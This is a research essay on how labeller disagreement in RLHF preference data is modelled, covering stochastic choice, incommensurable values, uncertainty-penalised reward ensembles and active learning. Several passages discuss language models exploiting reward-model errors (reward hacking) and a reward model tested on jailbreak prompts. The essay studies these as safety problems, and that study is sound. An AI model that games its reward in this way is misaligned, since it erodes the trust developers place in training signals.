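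There is moderate evidence that people's answers vary because of missing information. Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the disagreements in their sample to requests with more than one valid reading. They didn't test whether clarifying the requests would have led people to agree, and such a test would provide better evidence.

Some answers are careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other irregular behaviour. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the inconsistent answers in the kidney study, where people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. A developer who assumes that inconsistent labellers were rushing could easily discard the most careful ones.

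The evidence that people are torn between two values is only indirect. People who are torn would probably give slow, unstable answers to close decisions, but so would people who are nearly indifferent, and none of these studies asked participants which they were. The method used for VariErr could help provide more direct evidence. If labellers explained their choices between the two replies and later judged everyone's explanations, members of opposed groups would probably endorse only their own side's explanations. Labellers who were torn might endorse the arguments for both honesty and comfort, and still be unable to say which reply was better.

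## When variation expresses a considered value

Suppose one labeller is a retired nurse who spent years giving families bad news. She thinks the user who asks about the father's diagnosis deserves both a straight answer and comfort. She has thought about it at length and still can't say which matters more in this case. When a developer asks her to compare the two replies many times over several months, she chooses each about half the time. A reward model fitted to her answers would give both replies the same score, and under both uncertainty splits, nearly all the uncertainty would count as aleatoric.

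There is an argument that this label is out of place:

1. To call variation in someone's answers noise, we need a target that the answers stray from.
2. Behaviour alone doesn't fix the target, because many combinations of a target and a way of missing it predict the same answers.
3. Some people endorse two considerations, even on reflection, without ranking them in a particular case.
4. So in those cases "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't apply until somebody stipulates a target.

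If the argument works, a better ensemble wouldn't help with the nurse's answers, because nobody has yet settled what the uncertainty is about.

### Noise and what it strays from

A bathroom scale is noisy if its readings scatter around a person's true weight. Without a true weight, the readings would only be different numbers. The nurse's choices are noisy in this sense only if she really prefers one reply or values them equally, and her choices scatter around that fact.

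Economists who use random utility theory can reply that they need no such fact. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tests this theory against two rivals. Under the theory, a person always chooses the best option, but by a standard that shifts with her mood, her information and the framing of the question. The probability that she chooses A is the probability that her current standard ranks A first. If honesty matters more to the nurse on half her days and comfort on the other half, her choice probability is 0.5, even though she has never made a mistake. A developer can take that probability as the target and call the remaining uncertainty about her next answer aleatoric.

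This successfully defends the word "aleatoric". Coin tosses are the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, and a coin that lands tails hasn't deviated from anything. The argument should therefore be that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" both require a target to predict, which may simply be the next answer, and that "noise" also requires something for the answers to deviate from.

But a developer who accepts the defence is only predicting clicks, whereas RLHF uses the difference between two reward model scores to measure how much better one reply is. A choice probability of 0.5 could mean that the nurse had a strong preference each day or that the nurse never cared. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, list three explanations for choices that vary: the person's preferences change, the preferences are stable but the person makes mistakes, or the person wants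 to vary. They add that conclusions about what would benefit the person depend heavily on the explanation.

### Many targets behind one record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer what people want from what they do, without assuming how rational they are. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A planner and reward function fit the observed behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces that behaviour.

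"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because there is always some planner (a rule for turning preferences into actions) that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation can't reveal which reward function is right, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the person acts in every situation.

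Their proof concerns behaviour without chance, but the point carries over to choice probabilities. Suppose a colleague of the nurse chooses the plain reply 90% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

- She prefers the plain reply by 2.2 points and makes errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes.
- She prefers the comforting reply by 2.2 points and tends to choose whichever reply she likes less.
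- She has no preference, but some habit leads her to the plain reply nine times out of ten.

We can't separate a person's real preferences from their exact opposite by picking the simplest explanation of their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner, and reversing both adds very little to that program. By the same measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed. Another is that they want exactly what they do.

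They also conjecture that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is more complex than these. For example, it would have to cover why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with examples and past failures to find a simple theory, but they don't prove it.

In ordinary life, people agree well enough about what others want, and nobody takes the second explanation of the colleague's choices seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and say that people must therefore share "normative assumptions" (beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational) that observation alone can't supply. Assuming that people usually choose what they prefer is enough to dismiss the reversed explanation, and the Bradley–Terry model has this assumption built in.

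The nurse's case requires a much more debatable assumption, that some ranking lies behind her even record. The obvious next step is to ask her, but formally her answer is just more behaviour, which a suitable planner could also explain. In practice, her answer is good evidence if we assume that she is sincere and knows what she values. Even that assumption has limits, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. So the theorem doesn't make preferences unknowable, but a developer who infers a tie from the nurse's choices has added an assumption to the data.

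### Testing for indifference with a small improvement

Philosophers distinguish a tie from a conflict by asking whether a slight improvement to one option would make it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be, so the careers aren't equally good either. The encyclopedia calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

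The developer tests the nurse by writing A+, a slightly improved version of the plain reply A that explains one medical term more clearly. The nurse chooses A+ over A 90% of the time, so she notices and values the improvement. If she were indifferent between A and the comforting reply B, she should choose A+ over B about 90% of the time. If she is torn, a clearer medical term does little to settle whether honesty matters more than comfort, and she might choose A+ over B only 52% of the time.

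A Bradley–Terry model can't represent the second pattern because its score differences add up. If A+ scores 2.2 points above A, and A and B score the same, then A+ must score 2.2 points above B. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit is a compromise that mispredicts all of them.

| Comparison | Torn labeller's choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 77% |
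| A over B | 50% | 37% |
| A+ over B | 52% | 65% |

The fitted scores put the comforting reply ahead of the original plain one, although the nurse chose each of them half the time.

A developer could instead let the amount of noise vary between comparisons by dividing the lead by a noise scale s before applying the logistic function. A 2.2-point lead gives the usual 90% when s is 1, but s has to be about 27 to give 52%. The developer would conclude that the nurse is about 27 times as noisy when she weighs honesty against comfort as when she compares two plain replies. If the data contained only comparisons with B, the standard model would fit perfectly, but its scores would put A+ just 0.08 points ahead of A, which gives the improvement almost no value.

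The test rules out indifference, but other explanations can also produce a flat response. Suppose the nurse has a ranking but doesn't know it, and thinks A's lead over B is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 points. Improving A by 1 point then raises the chance that it is better than B only from 50% to 55%. Or suppose, as in random utility theory, that she ranks honesty first on half her days and comfort first on the rest. A+ then beats B on the same days that A did. A crowd of two opposed groups gives a flat response for a similar reason, so the developer has to run the test on one person at a time.

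### What makes a choice hard

Philosophers who accept that the response is flat disagree about why, and the right label for the uncertainty depends on who is correct.

Some hold that there is always a ranking and that we sometimes fail to discover it. On this view, the nurse's uncertainty about the two replies is epistemic. It would still be epistemic if nobody could ever gather all the relevant knowledge, but no available data would then reduce it.

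Others, most influentially John Broome, blame vagueness. If someone is borderline bald, counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. "Better than" may be vague in the same way, so that it is neither true nor false that the plain reply is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related point that the test can't distinguish options that are truly incomparable from options whose ranking is vague. Here, "epistemic" is a poor label, because the nurse may know everything relevant about both replies. A developer could set a sharp cutoff, as an insurer might define baldness by a hair count, but the cutoff would be the developer's choice.

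Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument relies on the "collapsing principle" that A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A but not false that A is better than B. Suppose a series of ever better plain replies passes from a zone where they are incommensurable with B to a zone where they are better. If the border is vague, it contains some reply for which it is false that B is better but not false that the reply is better. By the principle, that reply is better than B, so it isn't on a vague border. Since vague borders plainly exist, Broome rejects the incommensurable zone. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle and advises caution about his conclusion. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the argument and presents a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability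 coexist.

Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She thinks that neither was and that they were too different to be equal, but that they can still be compared. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that sculptor, and a small step along one dimension shouldn't make two things incomparable, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The same reasoning would apply to a series of increasingly clumsy plain replies. Critics dispute this argument, and it does resemble the faulty argument that nobody is bald because losing a single hair never makes someone bald.

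If the replies are on a par, the nurse knows how they compare. Nothing about the comparison is random or unknown, so neither "aleatoric" nor "epistemic" describes it, although the developer may still be unsure whether she sees the replies this way.

These theories are about which option is better, whereas the argument concerns what people prefer. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two by defining A and B as on a par when it would be reasonable to prefer A and also reasonable to prefer B. On that definition, parity matters even if every labeller has a firm ranking. The half who always choose the plain reply and the half who always choose the comforting one could all be reasonable, so a developer couldn't infer from the split that one side was mistaken. Johan Gustafsson argues that, if Chang is right, a person's preferences can also have a fourth relation, which would describe the nurse directly.

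The claim that some people hold two values without ranking them doesn't depend on choosing between vagueness and parity, since either would make it true. Someone who rejects the claim has to say that there is a hidden ranking in every apparent case. The small-improvement test gives no evidence for that, though it may be true.

### People who vary their answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries that paid real money, and repeated each question. In three of the ten questions, one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever happened. In another three, one was clearly better. In the last four, the hard questions, neither was clearly better. One hard question offered a choice between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with equal chances of 16 and 94 tokens, where 20 tokens were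 worth a dollar.

When other questions separated the repetitions, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Even when the researchers announced that they would ask each question three times in a row, 71% gave different answers to the same question. Forgetting or a change of mood is unlikely to explain this. In both parts, almost all the variation occurred on the hard questions. In some repetitions, students could also pay one token, or 5 cents, for a coin toss to decide for them, and 29% did so at least once.

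Indifference doesn't explain these results well. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a coin toss, and students varied their answers to the hard questions even after the researchers accounted for how close the lotteries were in expected value. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the students who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that a wish to vary was the main cause. They acknowledge that random utility theory could still explain the repeated choices if a person's utility changed even between consecutive questions they knew were identical. The paid coin tosses are harder to explain with the version of the theory they tested, because a person who maximises expected utility at each moment has no reason to pay for one.

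A later experiment, which they describe in their 2022 overview, resembles the small-improvement test. Participants compared a sure sum with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could ask for a random mixture of the two. On average, participants wanted to mix for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12, so the sure sum could more than double without settling the choice.

People choosing between lotteries have a financial reason to hedge, but a labeller comparing two replies doesn't. Choices that affect other people are a closer parallel. The overview reports an experiment in which participants could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, have both people receive €5, or toss a coin to decide. About a third chose the coin. Only 6% did when the options were money or a mug for themselves. This suggests that people are more willing to leave a choice to chance when fairness conflicts with self-interest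 than when only their own tastes are involved.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the original design with 109 students in Rome and new lotteries. Participants again varied their choices even when they knew a question would be repeated, at rates of 27% for hard pairs and 20% for easy ones. Unlike in the Los Angeles study, difficulty didn't predict variation well. Variation was more common when attention-grabbing features of the lotteries conflicted, such as a high chance of the top prize and a high chance of nothing. Manghi and colleagues suggest that people's attention shifts between such features, which is less deliberate than a plan to hedge.

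These experiments show that people can vary their answers deliberately. They don't show that people have unranked values, because a person with a complete ranking might like mixtures best. Agranov and Ortoleva allow for both explanations and say that some variation comes from mistakes. If the nurse alternated because she thought that neither reply should always win, her choice probability of 0.5 would be what she wanted. A developer could correctly call the uncertainty about her next answer aleatoric, but would be wrong to call her answer an error.

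### A model with several priorities

Random utility theory gives the nurse one complete ranking at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, instead model a person who holds several priorities at once. Each priority ranks the options completely by itself and has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For a comparison of A with B, the model keeps two separate totals:

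evidence for A = sum of (weight × lead) over the priorities that favour A

evidence for B = sum of (weight × lead) over the priorities that favour B.

If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If the sum is high enough but the totals differ by less than a set fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more evidence.

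Suppose the nurse gives honesty and kindness a weight of 0.5 each. The plain reply, A, leads by 0.6 on honesty, and the comforting reply, B, leads by 0.6 on kindness. C and D are almost identical replies, with C ahead by 0.02 on honesty and D by 0.02 on kindness. A+ and C+ are versions of A and C that score 0.1 higher on honesty. The threshold for indifference is 0.04, and the fraction for conflict is a quarter.

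| Comparison | Evidence for each side | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | Conflict |
| A+ against B | 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| C against D | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| C+ against D | 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Prefers C+ |

The model reproduces the small-improvement test. The same gain settles the choice between C and D but leaves the nurse torn between A+ and B. The plain reply's lead on honesty would have to grow from 0.6 to 1.0 to end that conflict.

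A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference column, so it predicts the same choice probability for A+ against B as for C+ against D. Flanigan and Si prove that this loss of information applies more generally. If both thresholds are zero and each priority's judgment of a case doesn't depend on other cases, their model is equivalent to the family of random utility models that assign each option a score, which includes Bradley–Terry. Developers who train on forced choices therefore assume either that people are never indifferent or in conflict, or that when they are, they still answer as the difference in evidence would predict.

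Forced choices can also fail to reveal values that concern a whole policy. Suppose the nurse thinks that a chatbot should treat bereaved sons and bereaved daughters alike. This gives her a reason to choose the plain reply for a son if daughters get the plain reply, and comfort if daughters get comfort. A question about one son doesn't specify what daughters get, so the two reasons balance and the value doesn't affect her answer. Flanigan and Si prove that priorities which balance exactly like this can't be detected from pairwise choices, however many answers the developer collects.

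The loss can be large. In one example, a person allocates two goods between a relative and a stranger. If equal sharing has 99% of the weight and favouring family 1%, the choices reveal only the priority on family. A standard learner infers a rule that gives everything to the relative. That rule scores 0.985 below the best rule, while the worst possible rule scores 0.99 below it.

Flanigan and Si also examined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation and found hedging, self-correction, expressions of difficulty or similar signs of indecision in 18. One participant, torn between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." This is more direct evidence of conflict than unstable choices are, but it doesn't prove that the participant had no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can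 regret what they give up even when they clearly prefer what they chose. The interviews also don't show whether the conflict would have survived longer reflection.

### What reports of indecision add

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate what a learner loses by forcing people to choose. Their simulated people chose between candidates with five features, and the learner tried to recover how much weight each person gave to each feature. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model, and the simulated people departed from it only when they were indifferent or in conflict. In those cases, they either tossed a coin, followed the most important priority that decided between the candidates, or favoured the candidate most like themselves.

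The estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Most decisions based on them were still good, with an average loss of 0.5% to 2.6% of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates. But the worst single decisions lost 17% to 39% of the largest such difference.

The simulated people could then report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. A learner that received forced answers still had an error of 0.16, even though the people in that condition answered exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Indecision is informative because it shows that the evidence is either weak or closely balanced, which rules out many possible weights. Having people distinguish conflict from indifference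 made almost no difference. The forced method did better when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

The simulated people reported their states accurately apart from some noise, but real labellers may be less accurate. The learner also chose its questions carefully, and Flanigan and Si warn that the gains could be smaller with randomly chosen questions.

The simulation's measure of success poses a further difficulty. It compares the learner's decisions with the ones that maximise the weighted sum of the person's priorities. For the nurse, that sum favours A+ over B by 0.05, although she is in conflict about them. Flanigan and Si say they don't claim that the person most prefers the rule with the highest sum. They chose that rule as a convenient target, much as a developer might.

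### Reflection as the target

To avoid choosing a target arbitrarily, a developer might use the view that a labeller would hold after informed reflection. This target explains why a hurried click deserves less weight than a careful answer, and why a labeller who misread the message was wrong by her own standards. Uncertainty about the reflective view would be epistemic, and answers that departed from it would be errors.

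But reflection may have more than one endpoint. Suppose the nurse speaks to some families whom doctors had misled and others whom a blunt doctor had hurt. She would settle on the plain reply if she heard the misled families first, and on the comforting reply if she heard the same stories in the opposite order. Armstrong and Mindermann give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after researchers argued for one answer to a problem about rational choice. They also describe proposals such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until the two fit together, as "underdefined and disputed".

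If every reasonable route led the nurse to the same reply, she would have a reflective ranking that the developer did not yet know. If the routes led to different replies, there would be no single ranking to discover. The developer could pick a route at random and call the outcome aleatoric, but the randomness would come from that procedure, not from the nurse. She might also remain torn whichever route she took. She would then have a definite reflective view that both values matter and neither outweighs the other here.

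Defenders of the distinction have a good reply to this last case: they can add "no ranking" to the list of views a labeller might hold. A developer may be unsure whether the nurse prefers A, prefers B, values them equally or doesn't rank them, and that uncertainty is epistemic in the ordinary sense. A better interface could reduce it. Once the developer learns that she doesn't rank them, no uncertainty about her view remains.

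Given this reply, the argument supports the conclusion that a target must allow for people who have no ranking, but not that the distinction is incoherent. Ordinary reward models don't allow for such people, because they give every response a score, so any two responses are either ranked or tied. If the target is "the response this labeller prefers", and she neither prefers one of the two responses nor values them equally, there is no correct answer for the developer to be uncertain about.

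The table applies this to the four explanations of the 50–50 case. It assumes that the developer has counted enough anonymous votes to know that the choice probability is 0.5. One column concerns the next click, which comes from a randomly drawn labeller. The other two concern which reply a particular labeller ranks higher, either as a settled view now or after informed reflection. "Neither" means that no such ranking exists. For the reflective view, "epistemic" assumes that every reasonable way of reflecting leads the labeller to the same ranking; otherwise the entry is "neither". The entries for two values assume that the labeller has no undiscovered ranking. If the target were one ranking shared by the whole crowd, opposed groups would also count as "neither".

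| Explanation of the even split | Next click | Settled view | Reflective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clicks | Aleatoric | Epistemic, or neither if the labeller has no view | Epistemic |
| Opposed groups | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Two values, neither outweighing the other | Aleatoric | Neither | Neither |
| Missing fact about the user | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic |

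## Penalising uncertain rewards and choosing what to label

Developers use uncertainty estimates during training to lower the rewards they trust least and to decide which comparisons people should label next. In both cases, a program acts on the estimate without anybody looking at the responses. If the estimate mixes ignorance with disagreement about values, that error will affect the language model's behaviour.

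### Where the variance penalty comes from

Training a language model to produce high-scoring responses tends to favour those that the reward model overrates. An ensemble of reward models gives some protection, because its members may not all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

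They imagine an adversary who wants the response to look bad. Suppose the developer's beliefs about its score form a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The adversary can replace this curve with a more pessimistic one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. If the adversary slides the curve down by d points, the divergence is d²/(2v), and the expected score plus the payment comes to

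μ − d + βd²/(2v).

The adversary picks the d that makes this smallest. The slope is zero at d = v/β, and substituting that value gives

penalised score = μ − v/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues prove that this change to the curve is optimal for the adversary. For beliefs of any shape, the penalised score is −β times the logarithm of the average of exp(−r/β), where r is the score. As β grows, the penalised score approaches the plain average of the scores, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

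A smaller β therefore means a heavier penalty. β also sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting point. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both purposes, but note that a developer could choose a separate value for each.

If β is 0.5, the penalty equals the variance. The plain reply about the father's diagnosis has a mean score of 1 and a variance of 1. A bland reply, which offers sympathy but doesn't answer the question, has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1. After the penalty, the plain reply scores 0 and the bland one 0.5. Considering only these two replies, and assuming the starting model was equally likely to give either, the trained model would give the plain reply 69% of the time without the penalty and 27% with it. If β is 0.1, the penalised scores are −4 and 0.1, and the trained model would almost never give the plain reply.

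The short rule can penalise too heavily when beliefs don't form a bell curve. If half the ensemble scores the plain reply at 2 and half at 0, the mean and variance are both 1. With β at 0.1, the short rule gives −4, although no member scored the reply below 0. The exact formula gives 0.07. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the short rule for small ensembles, because it's hard to estimate the shape of the distribution from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

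The penalty comes from a decision to guard against the worst case, and probability theory doesn't require it. Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule, μ + v/(2β), by treating exp(r/β) as the chance that a response is optimal and averaging that chance over the possible scores.

### One formula for ignorance and for opposed values

The plain reply's mean and variance could come from an ensemble trained on few similar replies, in which half the members predict 2 and half predict 0. They could also come from a population that the developer knows well, in which half the people value the reply at 2 and half at 0. In both cases, the short rule gives 0 and the exact formula gives 0.34.

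The adversary makes good sense for the ensemble, because the reply has a score that the developer doesn't know and that might be 0. More data should bring the members' scores closer together. If the variance fell to a tenth with the mean unchanged, the penalised score would rise to 0.9, well above the bland reply's score.

When the population is known, there is no hidden score to misestimate, so the adversary can only change the makeup of the population. With β at 0.5, the exact formula corresponds to a pessimistic population in which 98% of people value the reply at 0. More votes would not change the variance, so the penalty would be permanent.

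Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. If n people answer a comparison and a share p choose A, the standard error of A's estimated lead is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 answers, this is 0.20 points for an even split and 0.33 points for a 90–10 split. A penalty that tracked only this error would be smaller for the more contested replies, so the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters here. However, it is hard to find a number that measures only the epistemic part.

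The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model of Lou and colleagues shows how hard this is. They estimate the aleatoric part by adding up the variances that a model outputs for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and the epistemic part by taking the largest gap between the scores of three such models.

Lou and colleagues then tested the models on arithmetic, as a stand-in for unfamiliar material. The gap between models grew, as it should, but so did the variance within each model. They attribute the larger variance to a lack of knowledge, which makes it epistemic by their own definitions.

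The training data help to explain this result. Lou and colleagues used HelpSteer2, whose creators had then published only one combined rating per attribute for each response, so the data contained no disagreements between annotators about the same response. The model learned how far ratings tend to fall from its predictions, and that distance is large wherever it predicts badly.

Lou and colleagues accept that the two sources of uncertainty are hard to separate, and propose filtering out or penalising responses with high uncertainty from either. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid unreliable scores. But it would also filter out or penalise a response when there is reliable evidence that people hold opposite views of it.

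### When to penalise contested responses

A developer may have good reason to avoid a contested response even when nobody is mistaken about it. The best example comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who trained reward models on judgments of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and counted how often a model scored a harmful response higher than a safe response to the same prompt.

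Their cautious models ranked each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value its score has a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The categorical version in the table spreads probability over a fixed list of scores instead of assuming a bell curve.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
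| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The response that complied had a higher mean reward than the refusal, but also a higher variance, because it did well by one standard and badly by the other. Its lower quantile was below the refusal's.

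The cautious categorical model nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the standard model trained on both kinds of data, but its accuracy was two points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared scores and didn't train a chatbot on them, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is a prediction. The accuracy figure is an average over ordinary requests, so it wouldn't show a loss confined to contested ones.

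Caution is defensible here because the harm could be serious and could fall on people who never asked for the response, while a refusal harms the user much less. The variance doesn't measure this difference in harm. The method also works without a record of which standard each labeller applied, and developers often lack such a record.

Those reasons can also support the opposite choice. In the college admissions chatbot example, suppose again that information about the Pell Grant is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 20 points to the other 20%. If leaving the information out scores 0 for everyone, including it has a mean of 3.2 and a variance of about 71. With β at 0.5, the short rule gives about −67, the exact formula gives −0.9, and the 0.01 quantile is −1. All three values are below 0, so all three methods favour leaving the information out, which spares wealthy students a small annoyance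 but denies poorer students something they badly need.

The result also depends on an arbitrary baseline. Suppose we instead score including the information at 0 for everyone. Leaving it out is then worth 1 point to the wealthy students and −20 to the others, so it has the variance of 71, and all three rules favour including the information, even though nobody's gains or losses have changed. Comparisons show at most how much better one response is than another for each person, so they can't determine which response is contested unless the model adds an assumption. A common assumption is that a person's scores for different responses vary independently, but this tends to fail when people have opposed values, because what raises their score for one response lowers their score for the other.

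The same problem affects the two replies to the grieving user who asked whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved their father. If each labeller's scores for the plain and comforting replies sum to zero, both replies have the same variance, so the penalty lowers their scores equally and doesn't help choose between them. It only makes both less attractive relative to a third reply that nobody feels strongly about. The user could then get an evasive answer that neither group of labellers would have put first.

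A developer who wants to penalise a contested response should therefore be able to say who would be harmed, how badly, and why the less contested alternative is acceptable, none of which a variance can show.

### What the experiments support

Ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that the more cautious ways of combining scores helped, and Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, both for training and for choosing the best of several finished responses. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensemble members can share errors, which lets a language model exploit all of them at once. They reported that the lowest score can be a worse guide than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

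Penalties based on a single model's variance have helped too. Lou and colleagues used their reward model to rank a language model's own responses, then trained the language model on the resulting pairs. Training on every pair could make the language model worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty made it better than using a reward model designed for it. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the trained model beat its starting version 60.2% of the time without a penalty, and more often with a penalty on responses above an uncertainty threshold. The loosest of the three thresholds they tried worked best, because stricter ones left too few responses to learn from.

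GPT-4 judged these contests. Its verdicts are decent evidence that the penalty removed bad rewards, but poor evidence about responses that people disagree about, because a language model could win more often with one judge while no longer giving answers that a large minority of people want.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* goes further and penalises human disagreement deliberately. It scores each action as

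mean value / [1 + λ(a × ensemble spread + b × annotator spread)],

where λ, a and b are weights that the developer chooses. If all three are 1 and the mean is 1, a spread of 1 among the models halves the score, and so does a spread of 1 among the annotators. The method rests on an assumption that a reward is likely to be further from the truth where either spread is larger. This is plausible for careless annotators. Two people who understand a reply perfectly and value it differently are no evidence of an error.

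The division causes another problem for reward models. An action with a mean of −1 and no spread scores −1, but with a spread of 1 it scores −0.5, so uncertainty raises its score. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the mean is positive. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to choose one before the formula made sense.

In the main experiment, a program moved around a grid that contained a goal and three traps with misleading rewards. The method cut visits to the traps by 94% compared with a standard learner, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. Average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. The paper explains that the program was giving up the traps' rewards, as intended. But the goal was worth 10 points, so the low average leaves it unclear how often the program reached it. The method also did well on simulated robots. These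 tests simulated human feedback with three annotators who added noise to a reward, so the results don't show how the method handles disagreement over values.

*RewardUQ* examines how much to trust the uncertainty estimates themselves. It compares four designs: ensembles of small networks on top of a fixed language model, ensembles that adjust the language model itself, a model that randomly disables some of its connections, and a Bayesian version of the final layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They ranked the designs using a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes.

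No design was consistently best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Designs that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already served as a reward model. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose models, so its uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they needed to be. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

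*RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty estimates without reinforcement learning, so it can't show which design would best prevent exploitation. It also assumes that each comparison has a correct answer. A model that confidently picked the plain reply would gain or lose points depending on which reply the benchmark listed as preferred, even if people were evenly divided. The check on a model's uncertainty ranges penalises only ranges that miss the observed frequency, so a model could pass by making every range very wide.

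### Choosing comparisons by mutual information

Human labels are expensive, so developers often let a model choose which examples people should label (active learning). A simple rule picks the comparisons with the highest total entropy, but it can't distinguish the agreeing ensemble from the divided one, because both have the same total. Selecting by mutual information instead picks the comparison that divides the ensemble, where a person's vote should favour some members over others.

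This is sensible if an even split comes from random clicks, because another click would be just as random. Mutual information also forecasts short-run learning well, but only learning about the choice probability. Once all members predict 0.5 for the two replies to the grieving user, the program will pass over that comparison, however many others it has labelled. The developer then never collects the repeated votes or explanations that could show whether the labellers hold opposed values or are each torn between honesty and kindness.

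The rule doesn't avoid comparisons just because they are contested. An ideal statistician who starts from a uniform belief expects to gain 0.28 bits from the first vote. After ten votes that split evenly, the expected gain from the next vote is about 0.06 bits, and after ten votes for the same reply it is about 0.05. The gain falls because of the number of votes, and how they split makes little difference. However, the networks in an ensemble can predict 0.5 for a comparison without many votes on it, because they generalise from other comparisons, and they may all generalise in the same way.

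Ensemble members can also agree on a confident prediction where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority choices, and the models were as confident about pairs that divided annotators as about pairs the annotators agreed on. If an ensemble behaved similarly, mutual information would be low for the divisive pairs too, and the program would skip them as if annotators agreed.

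A different model can produce the opposite failure. Suppose a developer represents the even split with two opposed reward functions, and the program treats them as rival hypotheses but never lets one displace the other. Mutual information then stays at 1 bit, so the program would keep requesting votes on the same comparison, although more votes would only confirm that both groups exist.

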